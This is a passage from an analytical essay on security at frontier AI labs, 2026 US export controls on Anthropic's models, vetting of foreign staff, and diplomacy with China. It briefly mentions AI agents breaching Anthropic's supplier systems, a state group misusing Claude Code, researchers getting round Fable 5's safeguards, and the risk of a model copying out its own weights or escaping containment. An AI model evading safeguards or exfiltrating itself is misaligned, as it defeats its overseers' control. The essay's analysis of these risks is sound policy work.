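It is also hard to say which labs count as safety-focused. Anthropic clearly does, but the founders of OpenAI and DeepMind also worried about dangerous AI, as did Musk when he started xAI. On the best available evidence, Anthropic has published more detail about its security than most competitors, but nobody has shown that its defences are better. The ratings therefore do little to show that safety-focused labs in particular neglected security, but they do not vindicate those labs either. If concern about catastrophe had made security a priority from the beginning, these labs would probably have a much clearer lead by now.

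### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security company only a few months old, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, Musk's cost-cutting project in the US government, had founded the company. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration, sales, personnel and IT.

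Cathedral's draft report said the agents had reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said it had not reached model weights, source code, customers' conversations or Claude's answers.

The two companies disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and attacking a supplier's product. Cathedral's figure of 12 hours is compatible with this account if it covers only the route that worked.

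Anthropic and Cathedral also disagreed about Cathedral's conduct. The test took place under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses, but Anthropic said that Cathedral had not disclosed all its testing and had exaggerated the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and looked at as little data as possible. Both had an interest in their version. An alarming discovery was good publicity for Cathedral, which investors had valued at $1.4 billion and at least three federal agencies had hired, while Anthropic had to reassure its customers.

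Even by Anthropic's account, the intrusion was a security failure. RAND recommends that a lab at SL3 make sure any supplier with access to sensitive material is as secure as the lab itself. If the Slack messages contained details of unreleased research, some of Anthropic's methods were only as secure as the weakest business software with access to them. The hacker who entered OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 had found a similar weakness. Anthropic also said its monitors caught "some" of the activity, which implies that they missed the rest.

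The intrusion is not evidence that anyone could have taken Claude's weights. If Cathedral did fail to get through Anthropic's own software, that counts slightly in the company's favour, though a state could try for much longer and with better tools. An unnamed Trump administration official told The Washington Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind, which is a fair inference about the business systems. Anthropic said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws, but this is only mildly reassuring because a competent spy would try to avoid leaving any.

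Cathedral's speed is also a problem for RAND's scale, because the scale ranks attackers by people, time and money. If AI agents can do much of the work of skilled hackers, a small group may soon manage what once took a hundred people, and a lab with unchanged defences would drop to a lower level on the scale. Chowdhary notes that, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-backed group already tried this approach in 2025, using the company's Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations.

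### Building SL5

People from the labs, the security industry and the safety community have been trying to work out how a company could build to the SL5 standard. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that about 40 people were quietly working to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years. The group has grown since then, and the Institute for Security and Technology lists data centre operators and chip suppliers among its participants.

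In May 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a standard that turns that aim into requirements for data centres. Their June update has 43 controls and builds on the US government's general catalogue of security measures. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a lab has to plan them years in advance. A company can tighten its software in a few weeks, but it can't easily add shielding or separate wiring to a finished data centre.

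The update's target is protection against leading states by 2028 or 2029. Aschenbrenner expected AGI in about 2027, so on his timetable even a successful project would finish after AGI arrived. He had warned in 2024 that secure data centres would take years to build, and the target date supports that part of his argument. The standard would also protect only the labs that adopt it, and none of the leading labs' 2025 policies committed the company to SL5 by a fixed date.

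The project's leaders have both safety and national security reasons for the work. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* describes two aims: keeping unsafe models away from hostile states and other malicious groups, and containing the risk that people lose control of AI while researchers look for ways to align it. An isolated data centre makes it harder for a spy to steal a model and for the model to escape. This overlap is a reason to doubt that safety advocates must choose between their own goals and protection from China.

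*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Sella Nevo for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a rapid national effort to develop SL5 for American AI systems. The proposal follows from RAND's finding that labs probably can't reach SL5 alone. Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 RAND report, also warned that AI would increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources as well as states.

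The US government has accepted part of this argument. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with leading developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. It also called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres for military and intelligence use. A month earlier, members of Congress from both parties had introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the NSA write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states. Such advice could help a lab choose the right defences, but the lab would still have to pay for them and accept slower work.

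## What tighter controls cost, and whether they conflict with engagement

In 2026 the US government began to do some of what the critics had asked for. Its measures give an early idea of the drawbacks of stricter control, although the harshest had little to do with spies inside the labs.

### From the senators' letter to the June controls

On 29 April two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, wrote to the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) stressed that they asked about employees with ties to China as well as hackers. Banks's office published the text in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). The senators asked how many people had access to each company's model weights, how many of those were Chinese nationals,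 and whether the company closed any jobs to Chinese nationals. They also asked whether the company believed it could protect its weights from China, and what its policy was on telling the government if one of its own models tried to copy them out. The last question comes from AI safety research, so the letter combined the safety community's worry with that of the China hawks.

The senators relied partly on the Harris brothers' 2025 report and on the jury's verdict against Linwei Ding, part of which the judge later overturned.

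An offer of help followed on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to set up partnerships with willing AI companies. The agencies could share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks, and help protect data centres and vet staff. This is close to the partnership Jeffrey Ladish had wanted in 2024, but much less than the national project Aschenbrenner predicted, since any company could decline.

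A week later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took a far more drastic step. On 9 June Anthropic had launched its newest model in two versions. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected partners, and released Claude Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. On 12 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either version. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

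Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order covered employees because the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Chip makers and aerospace companies have worked under this "deemed export" rule for decades. But Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that Commerce had regularly sent private letters like this one to chip exporters, but about particular customers. An Anthropic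 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to selected partners | Open to the public |
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person; Anthropic shuts it off for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | No licence needed for approved US organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff | Still restricted |
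| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted; public access returns the next day |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 but kept the limits on Fable 5. Under that wording, they still needed a licence for Fable 5 for four days, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

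Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick had written that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The immediate cause of the controls was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models on the market could find the same software flaws, but that it trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the controls.

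None of these accounts involves a spy on Anthropic's staff, so the order is a poor test of Aschenbrenner's advice, which was to guard weights and methods, not to withdraw products. The order does show what can happen when a government bars a lab's foreign employees from the lab's work.

### Eighteen days without the models

The order most clearly hurt people who defend computer systems. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. They argued that Chinese hackers would keep using similar tools while American defenders lost theirs. Allies also lost access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU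 lost it within days.

The order did little to prevent theft. An export licence requirement does not stop a hacker from copying a model's weights, and it would not have applied to an American employee paid by Beijing. If a China-linked group had been using Mythos, the shutdown ended that, but closing the group's accounts would have been much less disruptive if Anthropic could identify them.

The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that America's lead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) cites The Information for this. The Information also reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models altogether. Officials left the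 idea out of an executive order on 2 June after companies objected, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

Eighteen days is too short to tell whether researchers would leave, and the companies had commercial reasons to complain. But the controls could return. Lutnick reserved the right in his letter of 26 June to change the requirements if circumstances changed, and Commerce is free to send a similar letter to another lab.

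### How many researchers come from China

A ban on foreign staff would affect much of the field. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that in July 2023 about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated abroad. It also cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

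These figures show how much AI research depends on people from China, but not how many Chinese nationals work at frontier labs. Many conference authors are academics, and someone who studied in Beijing may since have become an American citizen. The labs do not publish their own numbers, which is why Grassley and Banks asked for them. Even a full answer would show only how many people a ban would exclude, not how many of them are spies.

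Losing such researchers could also help China directly. The country recruits AI scientists through talent programmes and would be the main alternative for many of these researchers. Those who go home because an American lab has become unwelcoming can legally take years of know-how with them. For a critic who cares most about unpublished methods, that could be a worse loss than a stolen document, because the researchers also know which ideas failed.

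### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly nine in ten of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that covers both crimes. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, although many cases were still open and some defendants were out of reach abroad.

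Prosecutors had increasingly accused academics of hiding Chinese positions or funding, and several of these cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. Four months later, prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of prejudice, but he thought grouping the cases under one country's name had helped create a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. The judge in Ding's case later voiced a similar suspicion.

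The initiative also had successes. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology, and he received 20 years in prison. Because Xu worked for the state, his case is much better evidence of state espionage than Ding's. However, his capture did not depend on the initiative, since Belgian police had arrested him in April 2018, seven months before it began.

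Its harm to research is easier to see in researchers' attitudes than in their departures. In a survey of about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent, which Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers in the United States. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars ran the survey, so worried academics may have been more likely to respond.

This history may also explain why, by Aschenbrenner's account, someone in OpenAI's human resources department told him in 2023 that his worry about Chinese espionage was racist. The China Initiative had ended only the year before, amid accusations of racial profiling. That person could have been thinking of those accusations without having an opinion about talks with Beijing.

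### Vetting by conduct and access

Just Security proposes that labs judge people by their conduct and access rather than their nationality. Companies that handle weapons technology already work this way. One US arms-export rule allows certain transfers to foreign employees if the employer has checked them for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, or business ties. The rule does not treat nationality alone as a reason to refuse.

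The checks would become stricter as the damage an employee could do increased. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help build weapons, would have their foreign contacts examined more closely. The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something like a government security clearance, including questions about their debts, and would then be monitored continuously.

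Vetting staff would be manageable for weights. A company can thoroughly investigate the 20 or so people who should be able to copy them at SL3, without excluding anyone by nationality. Vetting would be harder for the company's methods, because far more researchers need to know them.

Californian law complicates counterintelligence vetting by outside firms. An employer there that pays a firm for a detailed background report must tell the candidate what it covers, get written consent and let the candidate ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with its subject. Just Security suggests that, under the June memorandum, the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. That would solve the employer's problem, but a researcher whom the government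 wrongly suspected might never learn why they were denied a promotion.

Nationality also affects access in other ways. Existing licence exemptions cover citizens of many partner countries but not of China, and the United States has a policy of refusing Chinese nationals licences for military technology. Just Security accepts that labs may have to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related tests. A test of foreign contacts is not neutral in practice either, because a Chinese engineer who phones home every week and visits each New Year has the contacts that the rule treats as a warning sign.

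Screening people by conduct would probably catch more spies than screening them by nationality. The two most important Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project were Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee, and Ted Hall, an American. A rule against foreigners would have excluded only Fuchs. Both men had a past in communist politics that a careful check might have found, but the project needed physicists too badly to be selective.

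### The hawks' reply

Grassley and Banks would answer that insiders are still the easiest way into a lab, and that Beijing can pressure some of them in ways no other government can. Citing the Harris brothers' report, they told the companies that China's Ministry of State Security deliberately targets ethnic Chinese, and that people with family or money on the mainland are easier to threaten. This is a serious objection to vetting by conduct, because an honest researcher may pass every check for ten years before someone pressures them through their parents.

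The labs themselves take the threat from insiders seriously. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that it expected people to keep applying for jobs under false identities, and that foreign states might pressure staff after they joined. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired a former FBI official to run its corporate security and has recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its own employees. None of this is evidence that China has placed an insider at a lab.

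The October arrest at OpenAI strengthens the case for watching insiders but weakens the case for judging them by nationality. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device there, is a Saudi who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked at Meta. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) reported in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that he had lived in the United States for more than a decade and held a green card. He has pleaded not guilty. A ban on Chinese staff would not have affected him. An ordinary export licence rule would not have either, because export law normally treats permanent residents like citizens.

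Threats against a researcher's parents are a good reason to limit what any one person can do. If copying the weights takes two people's approval and the hardware restricts how much data can leave, a frightened employee can hand less over to a blackmailer. The same limits protect equally well against an American with gambling debts. They do much less to protect a training method that the employee knows by heart, and there is no easy way to address the hawks' worry about coercion in that case.

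### Security as a help to diplomacy

The motive claim assumes that securing labs and talking to China are competing goals. But anyone who wanted an agreement with China had a reason to support better security if it makes an agreement more likely.

Aschenbrenner is the best-known person to argue that security helps engagement with China. He thought an early treaty would be too unstable, but in a later chapter of his essays he wanted the United States to offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. Beijing would get a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise of non-interference. In return, it would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. On this view, tighter lab security protects the American lead that would persuade China to negotiate.

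Beijing might respond to a widening gap with sabotage instead of talks. Washington might lose interest in a deal once it was far ahead, as Deogin's objection about the language of national survival implies. But the argument holds even if the two countries are level. No American government is likely to slow down if it thinks China could steal the unfinished models and carry on alone. Weak lab security therefore makes a mutual slowdown harder to agree on.

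Others, by contrast, expect security to fail eventually. For that reason, one effective altruist told Ladish and Lennart Heim in 2022 that treaties or mutual deterrence would probably be necessary. Chatham House similarly says export restrictions cannot fully stop valuable technology from spreading. Neither recommends abandoning controls. Negotiations take years, and defences that only delay a theft could still hold long enough for countries to reach an agreement.

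### Where the two can collide

Secrecy is one source of conflict. Chatham House complains that the June controls cut off foreign AI safety institutes as well as possible enemies, and so weakened the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in a crisis. Perfect secrecy would also remove the benefits of spying, which, as the effective altruist who favoured treaties pointed out, can reassure a nervous government and help it check whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

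Labs can avoid much of this conflict by guarding their weights and methods while publishing their safety test results, much as Helen Toner urged in her Senate testimony. The conflict remains for any agreement that limits what the two countries may train, because someone would have to confirm what was running inside data centres built to keep foreign states out. The verification chips that the Harris brothers want might one day make that check possible.

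Vetting can also discourage researchers from taking part in dialogue with China. Just Security discusses the risk of losing researchers to competitors but does not extend the point to diplomacy. Its preferred test raises the problem because a scientist needs regular travel to China and continuing contact with Chinese colleagues to take part in talks with Beijing, and a security officer would treat both as warning signs. An ambitious researcher at a frontier lab might sensibly decline an invitation to such talks. A strict nationality rule would at least not affect American participants. A lab could reduce the damage by sending people who have no access to weights or unreleased models, though they may also know less about the technology under discussion.

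Some organisations have combined talks with security. In autumn 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, briefed OpenAI staff at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Focal News' *Chinese AI Safety Delegation Briefs OpenAI Staff in San Francisco* (2026), drawing on Politico, reports that they discussed how countries might coordinate to slow the most powerful systems. The Americans were especially keen to know whether China would slow down if the United States did. By then OpenAI had turnstiles and separate areas for public and private meetings, so guests could visit without going near its most sensitive work.

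Anthropic published its accusations against three Chinese labs and four months later, in June, repeated its call for a global pause in AI development. The Trump administration likewise published its distillation advisory weeks before Trump was due to discuss AI with Xi.

Beijing objected to the advisory's public accusation and to possible American penalties, not to how the labs guard their servers. Someone who prioritised talks with China would therefore have had some reason to avoid accusing it in public, but much less reason to oppose background checks or isolated data centres, which a lab can introduce without mentioning China.
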